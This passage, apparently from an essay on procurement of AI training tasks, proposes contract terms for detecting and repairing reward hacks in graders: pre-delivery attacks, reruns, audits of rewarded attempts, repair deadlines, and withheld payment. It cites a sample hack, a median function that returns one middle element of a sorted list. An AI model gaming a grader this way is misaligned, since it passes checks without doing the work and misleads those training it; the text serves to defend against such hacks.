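| Attacks before delivery | Researchers name the attacking model and the number of attempts | The buyer chooses the attacker, what it can see and how often it tries |
| Repeated runs | Benchmark maintainers rerun reference solutions to find broken tasks | The seller reruns the reference solution and an empty attempt for as long as the buyer uses the task |
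| Audits during training | Zarov and colleagues audited every one to three days | The buyer audits random rewarded attempts at agreed points and reports confirmed hacks |
| Repairs | Zarov and colleagues fixed environments during the run | The seller repairs a reported flaw by a deadline, and the new grader must reject the hack and still accept stored correct solutions |

The two sides would need a rule for what counts as a hack. For code, they could use the three conditions that Yao and colleagues set for accepting a new test as evidence against a solution. For a research report, where nobody can run such a test, they could name an independent expert in advance to decide.

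A buyer may not want to show a seller its unreleased model's output. Often it can send a short example of the flaw instead. For the median task, this could be a three-line function that sorts the list and returns one middle element. If the seller has sold the same task to other buyers, the contract could also require it to send them the fix, since their models may be learning to exploit the same flaw.

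A seller can't reasonably guarantee a grader against every future model, but could guarantee it against a named model, or others of similar ability, for a set number of graded attempts. The buyer could hold back part of the price until training reaches that number without a confirmed hack. This would give the seller a reason to look for flaws before delivery. Even a full refund wouldn't make up for a failed run, though, because the computing can cost much more than the task.
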